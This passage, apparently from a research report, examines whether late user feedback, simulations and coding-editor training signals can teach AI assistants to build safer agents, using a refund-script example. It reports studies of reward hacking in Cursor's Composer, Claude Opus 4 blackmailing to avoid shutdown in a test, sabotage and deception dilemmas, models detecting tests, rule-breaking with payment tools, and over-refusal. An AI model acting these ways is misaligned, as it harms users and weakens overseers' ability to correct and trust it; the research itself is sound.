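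Liang and colleagues themselves warn that a simple simulated outcome may not capture cause and effect in processes with many stages. A running agent is such a process, since each customer message, script change or payment service update can affect what it does next.

### Running the agent first

If the outcome can be simulated for a shopper, it might also be possible for a builder. A company could connect the refund script from the chat to an invented inbox and a test payment account. Simulated customers would write in, some of them lying about returns. The log would show every refund and whether anyone had approved it. A person or a model could read the log and rate the reply that contained the script. Nobody would have to wait three weeks, remember the old chat or give up private records, and the rating would go to the right reply.

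Researchers have already built several parts of this process. *SecureVibe* runs each solution written by a coding agent against tests for function and security. A solution that works but isn't secure gets a reward of 0.5, one that is also secure gets 1, and one that fails both sets of tests gets −0.5. Training then compares eight attempts at the same task. If all eight work but only two are secure, the average reward is 0.625, so training discourages the other six even though their reward is positive. If all eight work but none is secure, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model that never adds a refund limit on its own would therefore need a hint. On types of vulnerability absent from training, the method raised the share of working, secure solutions by 11.5 percentage points on one benchmark and 7.1 on another.

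*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to rating advice by its consequences. Its advisor model reads an agent's work partway through a task and writes 16 alternative pieces of advice. The agent, which is not itself trained, continues once with each of them, and the advisor is rewarded when the agent completes the task. This raised a small agent's success rate on household tasks in a text-based world from 24% to 50%. An advisor trained only on factual questions also raised a larger agent's success rate with simulated retail customers from 50% to 58%. A similar system could train a chat assistant to advise people who build agents. However, these rewards measure task success, not harm. For example, if success meant only that customers got their refunds quickly, the advice that earns the most reward might be to leave out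 the approval step.

An assistant can also learn from outcomes what it should have written. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026), a teacher model sees an agent's attempts at a task and their grades, then writes the advice that would have helped most. A small advisor model learns to give that advice from the request alone. On a financial research benchmark, its advice raised a leading agent's score from 52.9% to 56.6%. The advisor learned general rules well, such as which instruction fixes which kind of mistake, but facts about a particular case helped only if they appeared in the request. An assistant could therefore learn a general rule such as "Ask for approval before large payments," but it could not infer a future change in a particular payment service from the owner's request.

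*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) put models in charge of buying for an imaginary food wholesaler for 90 days. In some versions, customers who received short deliveries quietly ordered less for weeks afterwards. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, faced this problem in 323 simulated quarters. In just 21.4% of them, the model wrote that its own short deliveries had caused the fall in orders, and in 3.7% it also protected all its customers within three days. So someone reading even a complete log may still miss the cause.

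A simulation offers a better way to find it, because researchers can restart the business from any morning and change one decision, whereas the shop owner can't rerun the last three weeks with a refund limit. Bansal and colleagues also used replays to train an open model, Qwen3.8-27B. In a business it had not seen before, the share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Average profit rose by about $1,500, but the results varied too much to rule out chance.

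Customer-service companies face almost the same problem as the refund agent. *CARE* (2026) tests an agent with a simulated customer and a simulated business, then judges it by what happened to the orders and after-sales requests, so an agent would not pass just by politely claiming success. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank runs 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes before customers use a new version of an agent. These tests have caught failures in the agent's use of tools. But Nubank's simulated tools return invented responses, and the bank still relies on live evaluation to see how customers fare.

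### Harms a simulation would miss

A simulation is most useful for finding faults that exist from the start and that somebody knows how to test for. In the web applications that Deng and colleagues audited, about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity, and the risk was concentrated in broken access control, injection of malicious input and faulty authentication. Before an application went live, a test could request private records as a stranger, which would have revealed that Moltbook's database was open.

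Rare events are harder to find by chance. If one refund request in a thousand is dishonest, a random batch of 100 simulated requests has a 9.5% chance of including one. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 requests, which would take around five hours at Nubank's speed. In the earlier calculation, harm took an average of 60 days to surface. A tester who thinks of dishonest customers can include one in the first batch. But if nobody thinks of them, and the simulated customers are always honest, no number of runs will reveal the missing limit.

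Simulated customers tend to be too easy to deal with. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators try the same 165 airline and retail tasks with the same agent. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which gave more information at once and complained less. The automatic scoring also often disagreed with the participants, who judged a third of its successes to be failures or only partial successes, and 70.6% of its failures to be successes. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the choice of simulator alone could change an agent's success rate by up to nine points. Simulators were the poorest substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a company that relied on them could miss problems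 that particularly affect those customers.

Reproducing the builder's environment is also difficult. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed real ChatGPT conversations with new OpenAI models to predict how often the models would misbehave after release. For one kind of deception about tool use, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, mainly because the test environment didn't match the real one. They had more success simulating tools for coding agents. When a model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The simulator needed a copy of the code, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. OpenAI had these for its own employees' work, but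 it would not have them for a small shop's inbox and accounts.

Models can also recognise artificial tests. In the same study, a model correctly classified at least 98.9% of sessions from conventional tests as tests, and misclassified only about 5% of real conversations as tests. If the refund agent's model classifies its customers as probably invented, it may act more carefully than it would with real ones.

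Other harms depend on what happens after the chat, such as the owner's edits or a change of model. A simulation that includes only the builder and her customers also cannot record harm to other people, like that done to Moltbook's users.

Late reports could help with failures that nobody thought to simulate. In the refund example, about six of the ten kinds of fault would receive at least one correct late rating. If each rating came with a comment and a reviewer could reproduce the fault, the company could add about six situations to its simulation and test every later model on them, without waiting for more builders to lose money.

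## Coding tools that learn from what users keep

Once the shop owner copies the refund script out of a chat, the chat company can't see what happens to it. A code editor with a built-in assistant stays open while she works, so its maker can see whether she keeps, rewrites or deletes a suggestion. Cursor, one such editor, has described how it trains models on this behaviour several times a day. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had acquired it, and Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product is now called Grok Build. Cursor published both of its posts on this training before the sale.

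### A reward for pressing Tab

Cursor's Tab model suggests the next edit as someone types, and the person presses the Tab key to accept it. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how the company turns those decisions into a reward. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns on average

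$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so training favours suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also takes into account the size of a suggestion and jumps to other parts of the code.

The company improves the model with a policy gradient, which estimates how a small change to the model would change its average reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

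Here $s$ is the state of the code, $a$ is the model's suggestion and $R$ is the reward. The formula works only if the suggestions come from the model being updated, so after each update the company has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. It can do this because Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and had to ignore far fewer, which makes the editor more pleasant to use. But users decide within seconds whether to accept a suggestion, and if they accept code that issues refunds without a limit, it earns the same reward as a safer version would.

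### A new model every five hours

Composer is Cursor's model for larger jobs that involve editing files and running commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes a similar training loop for it. The company collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become much worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

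An A/B test of Composer 1.5 gave these results.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---:|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The post doesn't give the number of users, the margins of error, the full reward formula, or how long an edit had to stay in the code to count. The dissatisfied follow-ups are the kind of implicit feedback that researchers extract from chats, but a chat company rarely has evidence like the edits that stay.

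This method suits quick feedback much better than late feedback. Jackson and colleagues write that the reward is noisy even with fresh data, and that training on an older version's output would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour too far. Composer usually gets a user's reaction within an hour. At one version every five hours, about 100 versions would come out in the three weeks before the shop owner noticed her loss. If harms take 60 days on average to surface, as in the earlier calculations, about 0.35% would appear within five hours. A company could still use later outcomes to train a separate reward model, which can score code from any version.

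Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because users would be judging a finished job. But the shop owner was also judging a finished job, and her script passed both of her tests.

### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Composer's training also led to reward hacking. The company originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples received no bad score. The company fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

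Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because part of its reward depended on its edits and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Staff monitoring the model noticed that the share of responses with edits had started to fall steeply, and they changed the reward. At Meta, by contrast, thumbs ratings discouraged clarifying questions. Neither reward measured whether a question was worth asking, as one about a refund limit would have been.

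Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will object, so each hack serves as a bug report. This is plausible for faults that annoy users or change a number the company already monitors, as both of these might, but a missing refund limit does neither.

Automated tests can provide a reward that doesn't depend on users' reactions. Cursor trained a later model, Composer 2.5, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In some of them, the model had to rebuild a deleted feature and pass the project's tests. The training also led to reward hacking.

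### Where the reward stops

Developers who work together usually propose changes as pull requests, which a colleague can review before merging them into the shared code. If a change causes trouble, they may revert (undo) it. The table lists these later events after the ones Cursor measures. The delays are approximate, except where Cursor gives a figure.

| Event | Typical delay | What it suggests | Does Cursor describe learning from it? |
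|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts a suggestion | Seconds | The code looks right | Yes, for Tab |
| User sends a follow-up | Usually within an hour | The result is or isn't satisfactory | Yes, for Composer |
| Edit stays in the code | Hours or days | Nobody has had a reason to change it | Yes, for an unstated period |
| Team merges the change | Hours or days | A reviewer, if there was one, approved it | No |
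| Team reverts the change | Days or months | It caused visible trouble | No |
| Someone fixes a security flaw | Weeks or months | Someone found the flaw | No |
| Running software causes harm | Any time after launch | The flaw had consequences | No |

The owner of a small shop probably has no colleague to review or merge her code, so several of these events would never happen. After she accepts an edit to her agent, the next event could be an incident.

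A merge is also weak evidence that code is secure. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined AI-written pull requests that attracted no discussion and found that their effect on vulnerabilities did not affect whether projects accepted them. But almost 99% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities, so reviewers rarely had a difference to notice.

### Insecure code that nobody changes

Whether an edit stays in the code would be a good safety reward if people tended to remove unsafe code. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, provide the most useful test of this. They followed the lines that people and coding agents added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026, and checked whether and why a later commit (a saved set of changes) altered or removed each one. They also ran a security scanner on the changed files before and after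 each commit.

| Measure | Agent rate relative to human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any later change or removal | 1.11 | 0.85–1.45 |
| Change by a bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06–2.16 |
| Change by a security fix | 1.20 | 0.82–1.75 |
| Change by a revert | 1.42 | 0.57–3.54 |
| Serious security findings when added | 1.51 | 1.33–1.70 |

A reward based on survival would not have clearly distinguished the agents' code from the human code, although the scanner found serious weaknesses about 50% more often in the agents' code. Security fixes didn't clearly differ either, but their interval is wide enough to include a substantial increase. Bug fixes were more informative but rare. Within 180 days, they had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human ones.

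The scanner can raise false alarms, and some of the "human" code may contain undetected AI suggestions. The study also compares authors, so it doesn't directly show whether an agent's insecure lines last as long as its secure ones.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked individual flaws instead. They scanned 302,600 commits that credited an AI assistant in public projects and found that these commits introduced 22,687 security issues, about 1.5 times as many as they fixed. Of all the issues tracked, most of which concerned untidy code rather than security, 22.7% were still in the latest version. The share was almost the same for issues more than nine months old as for those less than three months old. This suggests that issues not removed early tend to stay, although the two groups may come from different kinds of projects.

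In a Microsoft project, GitHub's Copilot assistant wrote code that put a user-supplied table name directly into a database query. An attacker could have used this to run other commands, and the code stayed in place for several weeks. A tool rewarded for edits that last a few days would have been rewarded for this code.

Reverts aren't a reliable sign of security problems either. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, counting reverts within 90 days of merging and searching the added code for risky patterns. Reverts followed 11.4% of Cursor's merged pull requests, 10.5% of Claude Code's and 11.5% of people's. But 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests contained a risky pattern, compared with 1.6% of Cursor's. Claude Code's pull requests were about five times as long, which gave them more room for such patterns. Kraishan identified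 reverts from the wording of commits to one file in each pull request, so the count may include reverts of other changes and miss rewrites that weren't described as reverts.

Kraishan found risky patterns in 2.9% of pull requests across all five agents, compared with 4.6% of those written by people. This seems to conflict with Xia and Miller's finding that agents write less secure code. However, the studies used different detectors, periods and units, and Kraishan's simple text patterns covered only eight kinds of weakness. We still don't know which group writes safer code, but neither study supports using survival or reverts as a substitute for checking security.

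Judging code by whether it survives can also penalise good code. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed about 649,000 lines of code in 215 projects and found that only 36% of the changes to agents' code were bug fixes. Others added features or adapted the code to a new environment. The lines that changed had lasted a median of about 40 days, far longer than Composer's five-hour cycle.

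Even the direction of a survival result can depend on how researchers calculate it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), a later study, compared code from Devin, an autonomous coding agent, with human code in 22 different ways. When the researchers treated every line as independent, developers changed Devin's code sooner in 15 of the 22 comparisons. That number fell to three when they accounted for how often lines in the same project change together. A company that rewards survival also has to decide whether a 10,000-line edit should count more than a ten-line one, and users would never see that choice.

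AI-written code may survive longest where people check it least. According to *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), flaws that AI introduces last longer and spread further when human review is shallow. A builder who never reads her code will keep nearly all of it, so her code would score highest under a reward based on survival.

The refund script poses another problem because its flaw is a missing check. After reading her bank statement, the owner might add a line above the refund command to stop large payments. All the original lines would stay, so the suggestion would still count as a complete success even after this repair. If the assistant had included an approval step and she had deleted it in the first week because it was tiresome, the safeguard would have counted as a mistake.

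### Tracing an incident back to a suggestion

To learn from the lost refunds, a company would have to trace them to the code that sent them, then to the commit that added the code, then to the conversation and model that produced the code. A *provenance record* stores the link between the code and the conversation.

Cursor already keeps such records for some customers. Its AI Code Tracking API can list which lines in a commit came from AI, along with the model and a conversation identifier. The API is an early version, available only on the Enterprise plan. A related feature, Cursor Blame, shows this information beside the code if a team's administrator turns it on. The tracking system counts a line as non-AI unless Cursor's own tools wrote it, so a script pasted from ChatGPT would look like the owner's own work.

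A shared format could help with this. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft standard that any company's tool could use to link lines of code to a model and a conversation. To trace a line, a developer finds the last commit that touched it and looks up the record for that commit. If the owner has since reformatted the line, the developer will find the owner's commit instead of the assistant's. The draft allows a fingerprint of the code that still matches after the code moves, but it leaves open how tools should handle merges and rewritten histories, and it doesn't cover code quality. Git AI's *Agent Blame*, an open-source alternative, stores its records with the project's history, so they don't depend on one company's database.

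Someone also has to work out which later changes were repairs. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) examined 4,505 merged pull requests from coding agents. Within 30 days, 22.9% had a later change that might have been a fix, but the researchers could verify a fix for only 4.5% of all the pull requests. Treating every possible fix as evidence of a fault would therefore be wrong about four times in five.

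A verified fix provides both the faulty code and a better version. In one example from Liu and colleagues, Copilot wrote a system command in a way that could let attackers add their own commands. A later commit, whose message began "Improve code security", replaced that code. A company could train on the two versions as a pair without anyone returning to the original conversation.

These studies used public projects, whereas a small shop's script is usually private and may have no saved history. Evidence of harm is kept outside the code, in a payment account or a server log. Cursor lets companies enforce Privacy Mode for their staff, which keeps code out of training. Its training data therefore probably includes less code from organisations with security teams, which are the most likely to find and fix a hidden flaw. Permission to train on code also doesn't clearly cover an agent's logs or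 the customers mentioned in them.

The company that sees the repair may not be the one that trained the model. OpenAI agreed in December to keep its models in the renamed product (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). With Privacy Mode off, Cursor may send prompts and "limited telemetry" to the developer of the user's chosen model. Cursor doesn't specify whether this data includes later changes to the code. If it doesn't, the editor's maker could see the owner add a refund limit three weeks later, but the developer of the model that left it out would not.

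## Whether training on chat changes how a model acts as an agent

Even if the owner's late thumbs-down reaches the company that trained the model, and training makes the script at fault less likely, the effect still has to extend to situations she never rated, either in the advice a later model gives or in how that model behaves when it acts as an agent itself. Extending from advice to action is the larger change, and researchers have studied it more directly.

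### The same rule in words and in actions

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two open models on a job much like the refund agent's. The models handled bank transfers under a rule that capped each transfer at $1,000 and banned splitting larger payments to avoid the cap. They had the same instructions in both versions of the test, but could only reply in text in one and also had a tool that moved simulated money in the other.

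Llama 3.1 never broke the rule when it answered only in text. With the tool, it broke or tried to break the rule in 63% of plain requests and 85% of requests that described the transfer as something like an internal adjustment. In one example, a model refused to send $2,000 when it had no tool, but sent two payments of $1,000 when it had one. Mistral 7B followed the rule on plain requests but broke it in 76% of the ambiguous ones.

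Both models are old, and the team compared two settings without training any model. Still, a user who rated only what these models wrote about the limit would have learned little about what they did with an account. The example also shows that the obvious fix to the owner's script, a cap on each refund, wouldn't stop an agent from sending several smaller ones.

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found a similar gap using 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most requests were legitimate but carried a risk the user hadn't mentioned, such as "delete some files" when some were important. All 19 open models scored poorly on safety, usually because they acted at the first opportunity instead of checking. Plaut suggests that developers' safety training may not carry over to complex agent tasks.

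### What Anthropic changed after Claude 4

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that chat training, which had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, was not enough for agents. It reports that nearly all of the alignment training for Claude 4 was ordinary chat without tools. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model ran a fictional company's email and discovered that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases. When Anthropic repeated a scaled-down version of the chat training on a smaller model, misbehaviour fell only slightly and then levelled off, according to its shorter account of the work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*.

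The team then tried several kinds of extra training data on Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on three fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | | 22% |
| An AI agent behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
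| The same, with the agent explaining its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
| An assistant advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice, without the final rewrite | Not stated | 19% |

Training on chat can change how a model acts as an agent. The most relevant evidence is the advice data, which consists entirely of chat. In each conversation, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gave careful advice. Training on these conversations changed how the model acted when it had tools and faced a dilemma itself. This took about one twenty-eighth as much text as training on examples resembling the test.

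The last row shows that most of the benefit depended on the quality of the replies. Claude had rewritten each one to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and most of the benefit disappeared without this rewriting. The team also tried using the preference model from ordinary training to choose examples of good behaviour. This worked even less well than the method that reached 15%, apparently because the preference model was bad at identifying proper behaviour in these dilemmas. A preference model trained on builders' ratings could have the same weakness if the builders had never seen an agent fail.

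Another drawback of training on examples close to the test was that it reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate automated audits, which would have left the company with a less useful test. The model trained on advice did better in the audits too. For the refund agent, the equivalent mistake would be to train the assistant on refund scripts until every one had a limit, then test it on more refund scripts and conclude that it had learned to build safe agents.

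Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations helped a little, even though the model never needed the tools. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Builders often give their agents names such as "Refund Assistant", so good behaviour that depends on the name Claude could weaken in those agents.

Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. That is a large improvement, but only on one family of fictional dilemmas, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack. Misbehaviour has continued outside such tests. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey, who works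 on Anthropic's interpretability team, writes that the company needs research into what happens inside models partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

### Reasons, criteria and bare approval

Other experiments also succeeded when the training explained what made a reply good. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents explaining a set of principles, then on simple conversations that followed those principles. Misbehaviour in agent dilemmas fell from 68% to 5% for one model and from 54% to 7% for another. Training without the documents, on conversations that included the assistant's reasoning, reduced it only to 48% and 14%. With far more of these conversations, the second model did as well without the documents as with them, so the documents may mainly reduce the number of conversations needed.

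Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*). Each conversation came with written criteria for a good reply, such as withdrawing a medical claim that nobody could verify. The new model did better than one trained for equally long on the usual data in 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On one set of impossible coding tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 14% to 40%.

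The team then ran a control close to the question about ratings. They trained on the same conversations from many fields, scoring the replies either on the written criteria or only on whether they were helpful and followed instructions. Training with the written criteria significantly improved results on 7 of 10 tests, while training with the general helpfulness score improved none.

A bare thumbs-down looks much more like that helpfulness score than like the training data that worked. It contains no reason or criteria, and it lacks even the better reply that Anthropic's less successful examples included. The comparison is indirect because none of these studies trained a model on ratings from people who had lived with the consequences. Late ratings would at least mark down the scripts that deserve it more often than immediate ratings would, but accuracy alone isn't enough to make a model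 apply the lesson in other situations.

Training that rewards one kind of misbehaviour can also lead to others. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues taught models about cheating on rewards, then trained them on tasks where cheating worked. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training they began trying to sabotage safety research. So if builders' immediate ratings reward an assistant for falsely claiming to have tested a script, it might also learn to misbehave well beyond chat. One remedy is to ask openly for the misbehaviour during training, which makes a model less likely to repeat it when nobody has asked.

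### Three lessons from one thumbs-down

Better advice to builders seems an easier goal, since the rating and the behaviour that has to change both belong to chat. Yet the owner's thumbs-down could teach an assistant to add a spending cap, to avoid refund scripts, or to write more warnings. Each would have led it away from the reply she disliked. For any two of these lessons, $A$ and $B$, Bayes' rule gives

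$$\frac{P(A\mid \text{down})}{P(B\mid \text{down})} = \frac{P(\text{down}\mid A)}{P(\text{down}\mid B)}\cdot\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

A thumbs-down on a script with no cap and no warning is equally likely under all three lessons, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the rating doesn't change the odds. The model's existing tendencies determine the outcome.

Suppose that it answers such requests with an unlimited script 90% of the time, adds only a warning 5% of the time, adds a cap 4% of the time and refuses 1% of the time. If training halves the share of unlimited scripts and changes nothing else about the model's preferences, the other replies grow in proportion. Warnings rise to 27.5%, caps to 22% and refusals to 5.5%. More than half of the improvement, if it is one, goes to replies that don't limit anything or don't help. (In a real model, related replies share parameters, so the shares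 wouldn't grow this neatly.)

Ratings of other replies could separate the lessons. The table shows how each one would judge three scripts.

| Script | "Add a cap" | "Avoid refund scripts" | "Write more warnings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no warning | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Cap, no warning | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Warning, no cap | Bad | Bad | Good |

A thumbs-up on the script with a cap would rule out both of the other lessons. But a company gets that rating only if the assistant already writes capped scripts sometimes, and builders may find the cap annoying before they need it.

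Even then, the ratings wouldn't show how far the lesson extends. Li and colleagues trained two copies of a small model on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy was first trained on documents that explained such preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. Afterwards the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Because the conversations were identical, the difference must have come from the explanations. A model that learns to cap refunds could likewise be learning to protect the owner's money or to distrust customers, and these two lessons would produce quite different agents.

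Training a model only on examples with correct outcomes can still make it more inclined to reward hack. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout found this with examples they had produced in a different context from the one used in training. Labeling the outcomes correctly doesn't control what else a model learns from the text.

### From a complaint to a principle or a test

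The owner could settle much of this by writing, "It sent £900 without asking me, and nothing in the script would have stopped it." Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, contrast the "single bit of information" in a binary reward with written feedback, which can locate an error, name a broken constraint or suggest a fix. In one of their methods, a model answers a question, reads a critique and tries again. Training then makes the model more likely to give the improved answer to the original question without seeing the critique. This matters because the next builder won't supply the owner's complaint. Ordinary training on the whole exchange improved the second attempts but hardly improved the first. The tests covered puzzles, mathematics and creative writing, so it is unknown whether the method would teach a model to include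 a safeguard.

Models can also apply written feedback too broadly. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, worked with instructions such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", which models tended to apply to other writing too. They trained the model to change its replies to requests where the instruction applies, and to keep its old replies to similar requests where it doesn't apply and to unrelated requests. GPT-4 wrote the first two kinds of request, and the unrelated ones came from an existing dataset. The training reduced this overgeneralization by 30%.

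For the owner's complaint, the first group might include agents that pay suppliers, order stock or delete files. A script that only lists pending refunds would belong in the second, because it needs no approval step. Someone still has to choose the principle. "Limit what a program can lose before a person looks" covers the whole first group, but "Cap refunds at £50" applies to only one agent in it and misses an agent that sends twenty refunds of £49.

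Li and colleagues have some evidence that it helps to teach the reason for a rule as well as the rule. When they taught one model rules alone, it reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. More detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explanations of the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

The complaint could also be turned into a simulated test that measures the most money an agent built with each new model's help can lose without approval. Once a fault can be measured, finding a fix may not take much human effort. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't used, and they beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.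 But all ten faults already had public benchmarks. Someone would first have to write one for missing spending limits, and the owner's account of what happened would help with that far more than her thumbs-down.

### The cost of too much caution

Safety training can make an assistant refuse more often, and Meta's reward model showed that users' reactions tend to penalise even valid refusals. In the OpenAI experiment, training on the written criteria raised refusals from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, where refusing was sometimes right, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Refusals didn't explain most of the gains, since the trained model also improved on 19 of 20 tests when the team counted only questions both models answered.

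A 1.2 percentage point increase in the refusal rate would mean 12,000 more refusals across the million agent-building conversations in the earlier example, which started with 10,000 harmful faults. Refusal rates for building agents could be quite different from those in everyday chat, and a refusal does much less harm than a drained account. But a builder refused by one assistant may get a script without limits from another.

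Plaut found a steeper trade-off when training agents directly. Across all the training runs, models that became safer became proportionally less helpful, and training on both goals together didn't remove the trade-off. Yet safety and helpfulness were almost unrelated in the training data, and some replies did well on both. An agent could look up the relevant information and then offer the user clear options before acting, as a good refund agent would with a large claim. The models didn't learn to do this. But Plaut tested fairly small models and one training method, and OpenAI's much larger system got better at coding while its alignment scores rose, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

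Plaut's other main result is more encouraging for late feedback. After safety training, a second round that rewarded only helpfulness left 84% of the safety gains in place. What a model learns about spending limits might likewise persist through later training on the immediate ratings of builders who dislike approval steps. But Plaut's first round used many pairs of complete attempts at the same task, one clearly safer than the other. That is far more instruction than nine late thumbs-downs would provide.
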